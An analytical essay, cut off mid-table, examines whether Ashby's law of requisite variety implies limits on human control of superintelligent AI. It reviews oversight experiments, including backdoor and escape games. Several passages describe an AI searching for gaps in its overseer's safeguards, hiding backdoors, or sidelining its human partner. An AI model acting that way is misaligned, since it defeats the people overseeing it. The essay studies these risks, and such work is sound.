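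The likelihood of the fourth case depends on how much people would have to tell the AI. If the AI already has concepts close to human ones, a short message might be enough to specify what people care about, just as you can ask a friend to "be tactful" without defining tact. If its concepts are very different, the message might have to be about as long as a full description of a human brain. The AI might then have to consult people, or a growing number of simulated human brains, on every major decision. It is unclear whether people would still be in control then.

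Assuming the AI is truthful makes the first case more striking, because people lose control without any deceit or hostility. It also makes the other cases look safer than they are. If the AI concealed its problems, the team might receive ten easy questions a day and think it was keeping up.

### The trapped queen

A chess example illustrates another way to lose control. White is an AI, and Black is a team of a person and a second AI. On each of Black's turns, the person rolls a die. If it lands on six, the person may move the queen or pass. Otherwise the second AI moves, and it can use any piece, including the queen. In a game of forty moves, the person gets about seven turns. The die represents the difference in speed between human and machine decisions.

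The person wants Black to win and tells the partner to put winning above everything. The partner is the much better player, so most of the person's moves are worse than its own would have been. It may therefore arrange its pieces so that the queen has few squares available and can do little harm. The person keeps every right the rules grant, but those rights hardly affect the game any more. As the gap in skill widens, the partner gains more by doing this. If real AIs behaved similarly, even one that sincerely pursued human goals might leave people with control in name only.

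This worry comes with an appeal to Ashby's law, which supposedly suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems. Capability doesn't appear in the law's floor of |D|/|R| outcomes, so with the person as regulator, one would have to assume that a more capable AI has more moves that lead to different outcomes. That assumption is hard to make in chess, where a grandmaster and a beginner who face the same position have the same legal moves. The grandmaster chooses better among them, and probably considers fewer of them seriously.

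In the game as described, the regulator is the AI partner. It tries to win, and the person's weak moves are among the disturbances. By restricting the queen's movement, it reduces the variety of those disturbances, H(D), instead of finding a response to each one. This is consistent with Ashby's inequality, since a lower H(D) lowers the minimum variety of outcomes. The example therefore illustrates how a machine might regulate a person, but a limit on human control would have to concern a person who regulates a machine.

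Perhaps regulation runs in both directions, with people setting the machine's policy and the machine shaping what people do and think. Ashby held that a species survives by stopping disturbances from reaching its gene-pattern. In a world full of advanced AIs, people might likewise have to stop the AIs' influence from reaching whatever plays the same role in human thought, and the law would limit how much they could block. Here people are the regulator and the AIs are the source of disturbances, but the essential variable is still vague. People's ideas change all the time, often for the better, and nobody can fill in the table until somebody decides which changes count as failures.

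Another problem is that the dilemma comes from an order that leaves out part of what the person wants. The trapped queen is a loss only because the person wants to take part as well as to win. A partner that fully shared both goals would accept a slightly lower chance of winning and leave the queen some freedom. If "winning" already includes the value of taking part, the person has no reason to complain about a partner that maximises it. Even a partner that cares only about winning may have to compromise, because the person can threaten to make bad moves on purpose. To rule that out, the partner would have to play almost without its queen, which would make a strong opponent harder to beat.

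### A control loop against evolution

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, reaches a far more sweeping conclusion. Remmelt Ellen, program coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has tried at least ten times to summarise Landry's arguments for others in the field. Ellen's essay *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* covers the central argument, called substrate-needs convergence.

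The argument is about an AI that no longer depends on people. *Limits to Control*, a short definition of the research field that has grown up around these ideas, describes it as any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions and maintains itself without humans or other organic life. Such an AI counts as safe if its operations keep the environment within the range that humans need to survive. This is a much lower standard than Yampolskiy's full control, because the AI doesn't have to obey anybody, but the AI has to meet it for hundreds of years. An earlier version of the definition, given by Ellen in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, required more than a thousand years.

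Landry's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The AI's parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones. It also keeps changing its own code as it learns.
2. The parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last or to spread.
3. Such parts become more common, whether or not anybody intended it. This is natural selection among machine parts.
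4. Machines and people need different conditions. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and the finished hardware can do without oxygen and water. Selection will therefore push the environment towards conditions in which people cannot live.
5. The AI's control system can correct only the effects it keeps track of, and these are a tiny part of the total.
6. The harmful changes therefore accumulate until humanity dies out. Landry expects this to take less than 500 years.

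The fifth step depends on Ellen's account of control, in which an engineer who wants to control such an AI must have it detect, model and simulate its effects internally, compare them with some reference, and then correct them in the outside world. Neither of the two definitions of the field mentions Ashby or variety, but the step closely resembles the entropy form of the law. Here the regulator is the AI's own control system, the disturbances are the side effects of the AI's own parts, and the essential variables are the conditions for human life. H(D) is enormous, and I(D;R) is small by comparison.

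That alone would prove little, because buffering might absorb nearly all the disturbances. The slight warmth from a computer chip, for example, disperses without affecting anyone's survival. The argument therefore appeals to natural selection. Effects that help the hardware spread need not cancel out or fade away, because they make their own causes more common. This improves on arguments that only count states, because it gives a reason to expect the uncorrected effects to add up in a harmful direction.

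But a control system doesn't have to track every effect to protect people. It could measure oxygen and temperature and correct them whenever they drift, as a thermostat does without identifying each draught. Defenders of Landry's argument reply that people depend on innumerable conditions, and that no built-in system could monitor them all. This is a sensible worry about slow poisons that nobody has thought to look for, but it is less convincing about dangers that become apparent while there is still time to act.

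A more general reply is that whether an intelligent system can model and manage its surroundings seems to depend on the system and the world it is in. One can easily invent a simple world in which control works. To show that control is impossible in the real world, Landry would have to identify the feature of it that makes every possible control system fail.

Suppose, as a toy model, that harmful parts make up a small share x of all the AI's parts. In each generation they multiply 10% faster than the rest, inspections then remove a fraction c of them, and design changes add a small new share m. The next generation's share is roughly 1.1 × (1 − c) × x + m. If inspections catch only 5% of the harmful parts, the multiplier on x is 1.045, and the harmful parts spread until they dominate. If inspections catch 20%, the multiplier is 0.88 and the share settles at m/0.12, or about eight times m,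 so control succeeds even though inspections miss four harmful parts out of five. To keep the harmful parts from spreading, inspections must catch more than about 9% of them.

So the fact that selection works through many more effects than a controller can track doesn't settle whether control will fail. The model leaves out a good deal. A learning system might produce harmful parts that inspection never detects, and for those c would be zero. Landry's conclusion would follow if such parts were bound to appear and nobody could correct the damage in any other way, but both claims need proof.

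Engineers might also install many independent safeguards, so that control would be lost only if all of them failed at once. Defenders of the argument answer that this works for aircraft, where engineers know what has to stay safe, but not for a system that keeps reorganising itself in ways its designers didn't foresee. They add that anyone who disagrees must show that the selection pressures are simple enough for the AI to model. Like Yampolskiy's appeal to the burden of proof, this demand doesn't show that control is impossible.

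Sceptics have asked for a small, fully specified model that demonstrates the argument. Its defenders have replied that a simple model would leave out something essential, while a complete one would be so long that most readers would give up. That may be true of a complete formal proof, but even an incomplete model could show which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The programme for Limits to Control, a three-day workshop planned for June 2025 at the University of Louisville, did include a session on toy models of control. The organisers expected Yampolskiy and Landry to attend, along with Anders Sandberg, who was to speak on whether any of the theoretical limits on control are informative.

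### Control as setting and achieving goals

All these arguments are about keeping an AI, or its effects, within bounds. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Winning a fair lottery once doesn't count as control either, because the winner can't do it reliably. Under this definition, people don't need to control any AI to be in control, and they can lose control even if no AI gains it.

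Control in this sense has four conditions. A person or group must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. They must have a system with a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. That system must have requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues explain as enough capacity to counteract whatever gets in the way. The goals of its parts must also fit well enough with those of the whole. A delivery company fails this last condition if a driver steals the parcels, even though the driver has full control of the van.

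Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, which can be too low even when intrinsic variety is sufficient. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough to warm a house during a blizzard, but the house still gets cold if the owner has capped its output to save fuel. Similarly, an army may have enough troops to stop an attack but have them in the wrong place.

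This is a useful correction to arguments based on every response a regulator could conceivably make, but it doesn't quite capture what the law measures. The earlier regulator that chose responses at random used all of them, so its effective variety seems complete, yet it regulated nothing. Chin and colleagues would presumably blame its sensing or decisions, which fall under their condition about the control loop.

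A bigger difficulty is that they stretch "variety" to include strength, speed and reach. Their examples of insufficient variety include a fire hose that is too short and a political party that cannot afford advertisements. But two heaters that can only be on or off each have one bit of variety in Ashby's sense, even if one is ten times as powerful and is the only one that can cope with a blizzard. The weak heater fails because neither of its two responses is the right one. The covering definition works well here because it depends on which responses are available. But if every missing ability counts as missing variety, the condition means little more than that a system fails when it lacks something it needs.

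Other examples fit Ashby's idea better. A missile defence system that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once, because it must respond to far more combinations. A guard who passes a door every three minutes may leave it unwatched for two and a half of them. The guard has the right response to a burglar but gets the information too late.

AI can upset the balance by reducing the variety of a human system. For example, doctors who regularly used AI during endoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, down from eleven with human staff. Klarna cut its workforce, found that service had suffered, especially in unusual cases, and started hiring people again. AI can also upset the balance by increasing the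 variety of the environment. Courts now have to put far more effort into checking fake evidence than it takes to produce, and journals and conferences receive more poor submissions than their reviewers can handle.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can partly lose control through AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that such losses have long been possible. The AI doesn't need goals of its own. For example, a court that can no longer tell real evidence from fake has lost some control over its task, even though no machine has taken it over. Chin and colleagues' definition also counts missing a train as a loss of control, so the fact that such losses happen is weak evidence about human extinction.

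Chin and colleagues use variety most literally when they discuss humanity as a whole. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for businesses that access language models through an online interface. When many organisations let a few similar models make their decisions, they make the same mistakes, and humanity has fewer ways to respond to a shock. Chin and colleagues recommend more competition and, for the most important companies, stricter duties similar to the rules for very large banks.

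Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. A company that restricts its drivers' discretion makes them easier to coordinate but less able to deal with a blocked road. This resembles Yampolskiy's dilemma about restricting an AI's outputs, but it is weaker, because Chin and colleagues say that variety and alignment often conflict but that better alignment can sometimes require more variety. They expect managers to keep adjusting the balance, whereas Yampolskiy expects every restriction that gives people control to make the AI unsafe.

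Yampolskiy agrees with Chin and colleagues that no system has enough variety to meet every possible disturbance, but they draw opposite conclusions. Chin and colleagues infer that absolute control was never possible for anyone, so a sensible standard is whether failures stay small enough to recover from. Yampolskiy would answer that humans could not recover from extinction, and that the framework offers no guarantee against it. Chin and colleagues accept that, in an extreme scenario, AI might add more variety to the environment than any human system could handle.

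They leave for later work the case where others in the environment react to what a regulator does. That may be the most important case for superintelligence. A regulator that can handle 99% of disturbances succeeds 99% of the time if they arrive at random. But an opponent who can choose the disturbance will look for the remaining 1%, and the same regulator may then fail every time.

### Who regulates what

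The arguments use similar language about quite different arrangements.

| Argument | Regulator | Disturbances | What has to stay acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's questions | Human supervisors | Decisions the AI is unsure about | The results of those decisions |
| The trapped queen | The AI partner | The person's weak moves, among others | Black's chances of winning |
| Substrate-needs convergence | The AI's own control system | Side effects of the AI's parts | Conditions for human life |
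| Setting and achieving goals | A person, a group or humanity, with its tools | Anything that gets in the way, including the effects of AI | Progress towards the goals |

The arguments don't simply add up to a stronger case, because their regulators differ. Supervisors who get too many questions would like the AI to handle more by itself. A control system that cannot keep up with the AI's side effects would benefit from more variety. But the chess player has a partner that regulates too well.

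## Does a system with more states escape control?

The simplest argument from the law is that a superintelligence will have more possible states or moves than its overseers, so they cannot control it. This argument assumes that a more intelligent system has more variety, and that a regulator cannot control a system that has more variety than the regulator does. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

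### From intelligence to variety

Ashby saw intelligence as appropriate selection. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* adds that the choices must be better than chance. On this view, intelligence consists largely in ruling things out. Someone who finds the one right answer among 1,024 candidates has made a 10-bit selection.

A test with 20 questions and four possible answers to each can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways. A random-number generator produces all of them equally often, so it has a variety of 40 bits, the most possible, but on average it gets only five questions right. A student who knows the subject hands in the same sheet every time and so has a variety of zero bits.

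If the questions change, the student's answers change too, but the generator's answers remain unrelated to the questions. The generator has plenty of variety, but its I(D;R) is zero, like that of the regulator that chose its responses at random. High channel capacity isn't enough either, since an optical fibre carries far more bits per second than a person can but doesn't select anything.

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, starts from the premise that a controlling system needs at least as many states as the system it controls. He adds that noise doesn't count, because a regulator benefits only from behaviour that is informed about its environment. He then tries to count the informed states of a human brain. With 100 trillion synapses that store 4.6 bits each, he gets 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, which he converts into about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states. English has roughly 2 ×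 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. Nikolić infers that a brain that had stopped learning could not tell most of them apart. Since people can, he concludes that human-level intelligence needs an extra level of adaptation.

Nikolić converts bits to states incorrectly. A synapse with 4.6 bits has about 24 states, and he multiplies 24 by the number of synapses. To count the joint states of independent parts, one multiplies their numbers of states together, so three coins have eight joint states, not six. The brain in his example would have 24 to the power of 100 trillion states, more than enough to tell all those sentences apart, which takes only 61 bits. His smaller number would matter if a brain had to store a separate template for every sentence, but people understand new sentences by combining words they already know. One can therefore infer little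 about a system's ability from its number of states without knowing how it uses them.

A regulator with enough responses must still match them to the right conditions. The complexity researchers Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam point out in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) that there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten behaviours to ten conditions. Ten behaviours have a variety of 3.3 bits, but if only one assignment works, finding it takes 21.8 bits of selection.

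A chess engine can win without having more legal moves than its opponent. An engine that always plays the move it rates highest has no variety in a given position, so the law of requisite variety doesn't explain the opponent's defeat. Matching an AI's variety may also not be enough to control it, since the losing player had at least as much variety as the engine.

Still, capability often brings new options. An AI that can find flaws in software, for example, can do things that a weaker one cannot. A strong chess player also distinguishes positions that a beginner would treat alike, so their moves carry more information about the position. A superintelligence would probably have more variety than people in many areas that matter, but this is an empirical claim about each area and doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

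### How oversight fares when the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well weaker language models can oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model in both roles with the Elo system from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

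| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

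The figure for Debate is not encouraging, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Yampolskiy dismisses such chains as a regress. Engels and colleagues find that they can help, sometimes a great deal, but only if every check in the chain succeeds. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

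These results support the worry that people will struggle to oversee much more capable AI, but not the claim that the AI's greater variety would be the reason. More capable judges in Debate did better on three of the four sets of questions, although every judge had the same two verdicts to choose from. Debaters can write whatever they like, and their success hardly depended on their general ability.

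The rules of the game also affect who wins. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Under fair rules, an overseer 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of games. If the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, it wins half, and if they favour it by 800, it wins 91%. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than its opponent does, neither of which requires giving the overseer more responses.

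The figures are rough. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now far behind the best ones, and they misbehaved because their prompts told them to. In Backdoor Code, the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only slightly more than half the time. The estimate that oversight would succeed in only 10% of cases therefore seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the games' results.

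### What the overseer has to match

Suppose that a superintelligence does have far more variety than people. Whether this defeats them depends on what one counts. For an invented AI, the numbers might look like this:

| What one counts | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| States of one gigabyte of the AI's memory | 2 to the power of 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Outputs it could produce | 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 20 |
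| Outputs it is at all likely to produce | 1,024 | 10 |
| Kinds of output that need different responses | 2 | 1 |

An overseer has to match at most the number of outputs the system can produce, because the system's memory can change in billions of ways without affecting the outside world. Counting only the likely outputs is risky, since the disastrous one may be rare. But even the full count overstates how many responses the overseer needs if the same response works for most outputs.

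Suppose an overseer sees each of a system's 2²⁰ possible outputs and either allows it or stops it. Dividing 2²⁰ outputs by two responses gives a minimum of 524,288 different outcomes, if each response leads to a different outcome for every output. Stopping leads to the same outcome, that nothing happens, for all 1,048,576 outputs, so the minimum does not apply.

If stopping an output always prevents harm, the overseer needs only two responses, stop and allow. Stopping every output would be enough for safety, but the overseer has to allow some for the AI to be useful. This is true even if the AI has 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs.

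To use both responses well, the overseer has to know which outputs are harmful. If 1% are harmful and all outputs are equally likely, sorting them takes an average of about 0.08 bits of information per output, out of the 20 bits each output contains. Even that little information may be very hard to obtain. Whether a million lines of code contain a backdoor is a yes-or-no question, but experts could need months to answer it. An overseer who can't answer it has to either stop the program and lose whatever good it would have done, or let it run and risk the harm. Having more responses to choose from wouldn't make the question easier to answer.

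Harm can also come from a combination of outputs. An AI might place ten orders for chemicals that are harmless separately but make a poison when combined. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of ten outputs, but the overseer can still prevent the harm with two responses if it recognises the pattern before the last order goes through.

The more serious problem is harm that comes too quickly.

| Output | Allow | Stop |
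|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Useful result | Nothing happens |
| Harmful after an hour | Harm | Nothing happens |
| Harmful at once | Harm | Harm |

Suppose a stop takes one second to work, and the AI sends a command that deletes the only copy of a database in a tenth of a second. The database is lost whichever of the two buttons the overseer presses. Adding a thousand more buttons, such as ones that call the police or cut the AI's budget, would not save it. A rule that holds every command for a minute before it runs would solve the problem with the original two buttons. Whether the overseer can prevent the harm depends on what its responses achieve, which we can't determine by counting them.

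Chin and colleagues would describe the slow stop as a lack of temporal variety. Their example is a heating system that measures a room's temperature once a year. Speed increases variety in Ashby's sense to some extent, because an overseer who chooses between two responses every second has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of responses in a minute. But an overseer who chooses once a minute from 2⁶⁰ responses has the same variety, 60 bits a minute, and cannot interrupt anything that takes five seconds.

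In some cases, stopping the AI is harmful. If an AI is flying an aircraft, switching it off leaves the passengers without a pilot. Somebody has to take over and respond to the wind, the traffic and any failing engine. The law of requisite variety then matters a good deal, because whoever takes over has to match the variety of the disturbances the AI was dealing with. The number of states the AI has is still irrelevant. The more work people hand over to AI and forget how to do themselves, the less often simply stopping the AI will be acceptable.

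### The law of requisite complexity

The counting premise would hold if a stronger claim were true. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) generalises Ashby's law into a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. A superintelligence is presumably more complex than a person in almost any sense, so under this law people could never control one.

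Gershenson's example supports a weaker claim. An industrial robot that installs four types of screw has to distinguish at least four situations, and if the factory adds two new types, the robot has to distinguish six. That is right if each type needs different treatment. If the new screws differ from the old ones only in colour, the robot can ignore the difference, even though the set of screws is more varied.

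Gershenson's measure of complexity is another reason to doubt the generalisation. He multiplies "emergence", which is entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, by "self-organization", which is high when entropy is low. Complexity is therefore greatest between order and chaos and minimal at both extremes. Six equally likely disturbances are at the chaotic extreme, so their complexity is minimal. A controller that always gives the same response is at the orderly extreme, so it is just as complex as the disturbances and satisfies the law of requisite complexity. But if each disturbance leads to a different outcome under any one response, this controller lets all six outcomes occur and regulates nothing, and perfect regulation would need six responses.

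A controller can also succeed with less complexity than the system it controls. If complexity is emergence (entropy as a fraction of its maximum) times self-organization (one minus emergence), an AI whose outputs have 10 bits of entropy out of a possible 20 has a complexity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An overseer who stops the harmful 1% of outputs and allows the rest makes choices with 0.08 bits of entropy out of a possible 1, so its complexity is about 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.07. If stopping works, this overseer prevents all the harm.

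Gershenson has some evidence that complexity and good control go together. In simulations of traffic lights that adjust to nearby cars, the lights were more complex than the traffic at almost every traffic density, and they performed furthest from the theoretical optimum at the densities where they weren't. This suggests that complexity can be a useful guide for designing a controller for a varied environment, but it doesn't establish a minimum complexity that every controller must reach.

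### Matching at every scale

Bar-Yam (2004) developed a more careful extension of Ashby's law in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, pointing out that the original law ignores how the parts of a system have to act together. *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) gives the example of two people who cannot cooperate. They may be able to move many different objects, but they can't move a couch, because they have enough different behaviours but none at the scale the task requires.

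In the preprint of that paper, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) had already turned the idea into a theorem. They divide the regulating system into components and list, for each component, the conditions that require different behaviour from it. The system matches its environment if each component behaves differently under every condition on its list. They measure complexity at each scale. For a system of two components, complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole system, and complexity at scale 2 is the mutual information between the components, or how much their behaviour has in common. They prove that a system that matches its environment is at least as complex as the environment at every scale, however they are divided, as long as both are divided the same way.

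For example, suppose an AI runs in two data centres and can continue in either one if the other shuts down. Each centre has an operator who can leave the power on or switch it off. Assume that on half of all days both operators must switch the power off, and on the other half neither should.

| | Complexity at scale 1 | Complexity at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the situation requires | 1 bit | 1 bit |
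| Operators who act independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Operators who share a reliable alarm | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Independent operators have more variety overall than the situation requires, so they pass Ashby's test. They fail at scale 2, which proves that they cannot do the job. A shared alarm solves the problem by reducing the operators' combinations of actions from four to two. The sum across the scales is 2 bits in both cases, because Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's measure has a fixed total for components with given individual behaviours. Coordination at a large scale therefore always reduces independence at a smaller one.

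The multi-scale law therefore gives people who doubt that humans can control AI a better test than counting states, because it can expose a failure that the original law misses. This matters for AI because software is easy to copy. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also prove that exact copies that behave identically add no complexity at the smallest scale but extend the system's complexity to larger scales. Ten thousand such copies of an AI have no more different behaviours than one, but their effect could be ten thousand times as large, and an operator who can stop only one copy at a time may be far too slow.

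Identical behaviour can also help the overseer, because one piece of information then applies to every copy. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A cylinder contains a single atom, and an engineer who knows which half it is in can use a piston to extract a small, fixed amount of energy. If the atoms in a thousand cylinders are always on the same side, that one bit of information lets the engineer extract a thousand times as much energy. Similarly, an overseer who finds a dangerous flaw in one copy of an AI has found it in all of them, and a switch that stops every copy needs only two positions.

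The multi-scale law doesn't support the claim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam treat two conditions in the environment as distinct only if they require different behaviour. The finest scale can also be misleading. In their example, the molecules of a gas move in an enormous number of ways, but across a wide range of larger scales the only information left is the temperature. Someone who wants to keep a room warm can therefore ignore how individual molecules move.

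Like Ashby's law, the multi-scale law can prove that a system will fail but not that it will succeed. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* applies the law to armies, health care and the eurozone without calculating the complexities precisely, on the grounds that a rough comparison is enough when the mismatch is large. A defender of the counting premise could say the same about superintelligence, where the mismatch might be enormous, but would have to estimate how many of the AI's behaviours need different responses, and at what scale. A large difference in processing power or number of parameters doesn't provide that estimate.

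### An opponent that looks for gaps

The best defence of the counting premise is that a hostile AI, like any opponent who can choose the disturbance, would search for disturbances that the overseer cannot respond to. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* describes two fleets of equal size and power, one of which is more manoeuvrable. The more manoeuvrable fleet can respond to everything the other does, but the other cannot respond to some of its actions and so will probably lose.

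Suppose ten of the 1,048,576 outputs in the earlier example do harm before a stop can take effect. A random-number generator would produce one of them about once in 105,000 attempts. An AI that can identify them and selects for harm can produce one on the first attempt. The table and the overseer's responses are the same in both cases. Capability makes the AI dangerous here by letting it select well, which is what Ashby meant by intelligence.

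This is a strong reason to worry, but it doesn't depend on how many states the AI has. An AI with two possible outputs, one of which the overseer cannot stop, is more dangerous than an AI with a million outputs that the overseer can stop. An AI that has found an unstoppable output may use it every time. H(D) then falls to zero, and so does the law's minimum variety of outcomes, so under the entropy form this AI would be easier to regulate than the random-number generator. Against an opponent that chooses its outputs, the overseer has to look for rows of the table in which every response fails.

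The number of possible outputs still matters, because the more there are, the more likely it is that the overseer cannot handle at least one of them. Suppose each output independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being one the overseer cannot handle. The chance that at least one such output exists is 0.1% with 1,024 possible outputs and 65% with 1,048,576. The counting premise therefore contains some truth if greater capability gives an AI many new kinds of action, each of which might be one that nobody prepared for.

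The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the gaps are independent. In practice, one safeguard usually covers many outputs and either works for nearly all of them or fails for nearly all of them. An AI with no internet connection can't use any of a million ways to attack a distant computer, but if it finds a connection that nobody knew about, many of them become possible at once. So the chance of a gap depends less on the number of outputs than on how many separate safeguards have to hold and how reliable each one is.

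The AI also has to find the gap. If it can do so by reasoning privately, it needs only one attempt. If it has to experiment, its failed attempts may reveal what it is doing, and the overseer can switch it off or repair the weakness. If the overseer doesn't notice these attempts, or lets the AI continue after them, the chance of keeping control falls with each new one. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance of keeping control through repeated tests when a single failure of oversight is permanent. With a 10% risk of such a failure in each test, that chance falls below half after seven tests.

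Their experiments offer only mixed evidence that more capable models are better at finding gaps. In Backdoor Code, the stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked as programs. Among the working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. A superintelligence might well be better at hiding backdoors, but its success would depend on the overseer's weaknesses. We could not identify those weaknesses from the number of programs the superintelligence could write.

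## Does unpredictable behaviour rule out control?

Even if the number of actions an AI can take tells us little about whether people can control it, they might lose control because they can't predict its next action. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. He is mostly right about prediction, but a regulator can often do without prediction because it usually responds to what has already happened.

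### What the proof establishes

Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof works only if "predict" means predicting every decision. Someone who could predict most of a superintelligence's decisions might still be much less intelligent than it is, because the rest might be the ones that take intelligence. For example, anyone can predict what a superintelligence that wants to answer correctly will say when asked for 7 × 8. So the proof shows that every person will fail to predict at least one decision. It doesn't show that this decision will be important, or that people will be unable to deal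 with it once they see it.

The person must also work without help and at a reasonable speed. Someone who worked through a chess program's calculations with pencil and paper would eventually find its exact move, perhaps after many lifetimes, without becoming a strong player. A second copy of the program would find it much sooner. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, part of an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped write, allows for this by saying that people cannot predict the moves of a superhuman chess program "without machine aid". The copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, though, which is difficult outside a game, and a copy of a dangerous AI may also be dangerous.

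Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the AI, can't be right in general. A superintelligence that plays tic-tac-toe has few ways to surprise an adult who already knows the best moves. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that an AI less competent than a human may be unpredictable if it looks for solutions where people don't.

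He grants that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance, and says that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible but leaves room for "Safer AI". Here, as elsewhere, he argues only against the claim that safety can be guaranteed.

### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Yudkowsky, in a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, wrote of a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

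Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Under Vingean uncertainty, as an agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of where they will lead.

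A thought experiment shows how a skilled player's unpredictability differs from ordinary randomness. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

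If you think Deep Blue is equally likely to make any of 20 moves, your uncertainty about its next move is 4.3 bits. If you are 99% sure that it will win, your uncertainty about whether it wins is only 0.08 bits. Uncertainty about individual moves adds little uncertainty about the result, because Deep Blue selects whichever moves lead to a win.

A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. An overseer therefore shouldn't dismiss a capable AI's inexplicable behaviour as noise.

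But people can predict a result without being able to control it, so a predictable result is reassuring only if they want it. Kasparov could have been certain of losing and still been unable to prevent it. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone stop it.

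Yampolskiy also objects that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable result and most of them are unsafe. A self-driving car certain to reach the airport on time might do so by driving through a crowd. This problem does not show up in chess, where the rules allow only legal moves, so nobody had to worry that Deep Blue would win by poisoning its opponent. In the real world, we can be confident that an AI will achieve its goal and still know little about what will happen to the other things people care about. Somebody has to treat each of those as an essential variable too.

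Even so, keeping an essential variable within limits doesn't require predicting every step. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes are predictable at a coarser level of description. People often need only the coarse description. For example, a passenger wants to know that the car won't hit anybody and doesn't care about the exact angle of the wheels.

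### Eight faults and three lamps

In Ashby's table game, the regulator sees the disturber's row before it picks a column. In the entropy form of the law, the relevant quantity is I(D;R), the information that the response carries about the disturbance. This information can come from an earlier forecast or a recent sensor reading, as long as it arrives while a response can still work.

A hypothetical pump can develop any of eight equally likely faults, numbered 0 to 7, and its operator has eight repairs with the same numbers. The outcome is (d − r) mod 8, where d is the fault and r the repair. An outcome of 0 means the pump runs normally, and each other number is a different kind of breakdown. Nobody can do better than guess the next fault, so H(D) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

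Three lamps on the control panel show the fault number in binary. Fault 5, for example, is 101, so the first and third lamps light up. Some operators can see only some of the lamps.

| Lamps the operator sees | Most information the response can carry | Least uncertainty left in the outcome | Chance that the pump runs normally |
|---|---|---|---|
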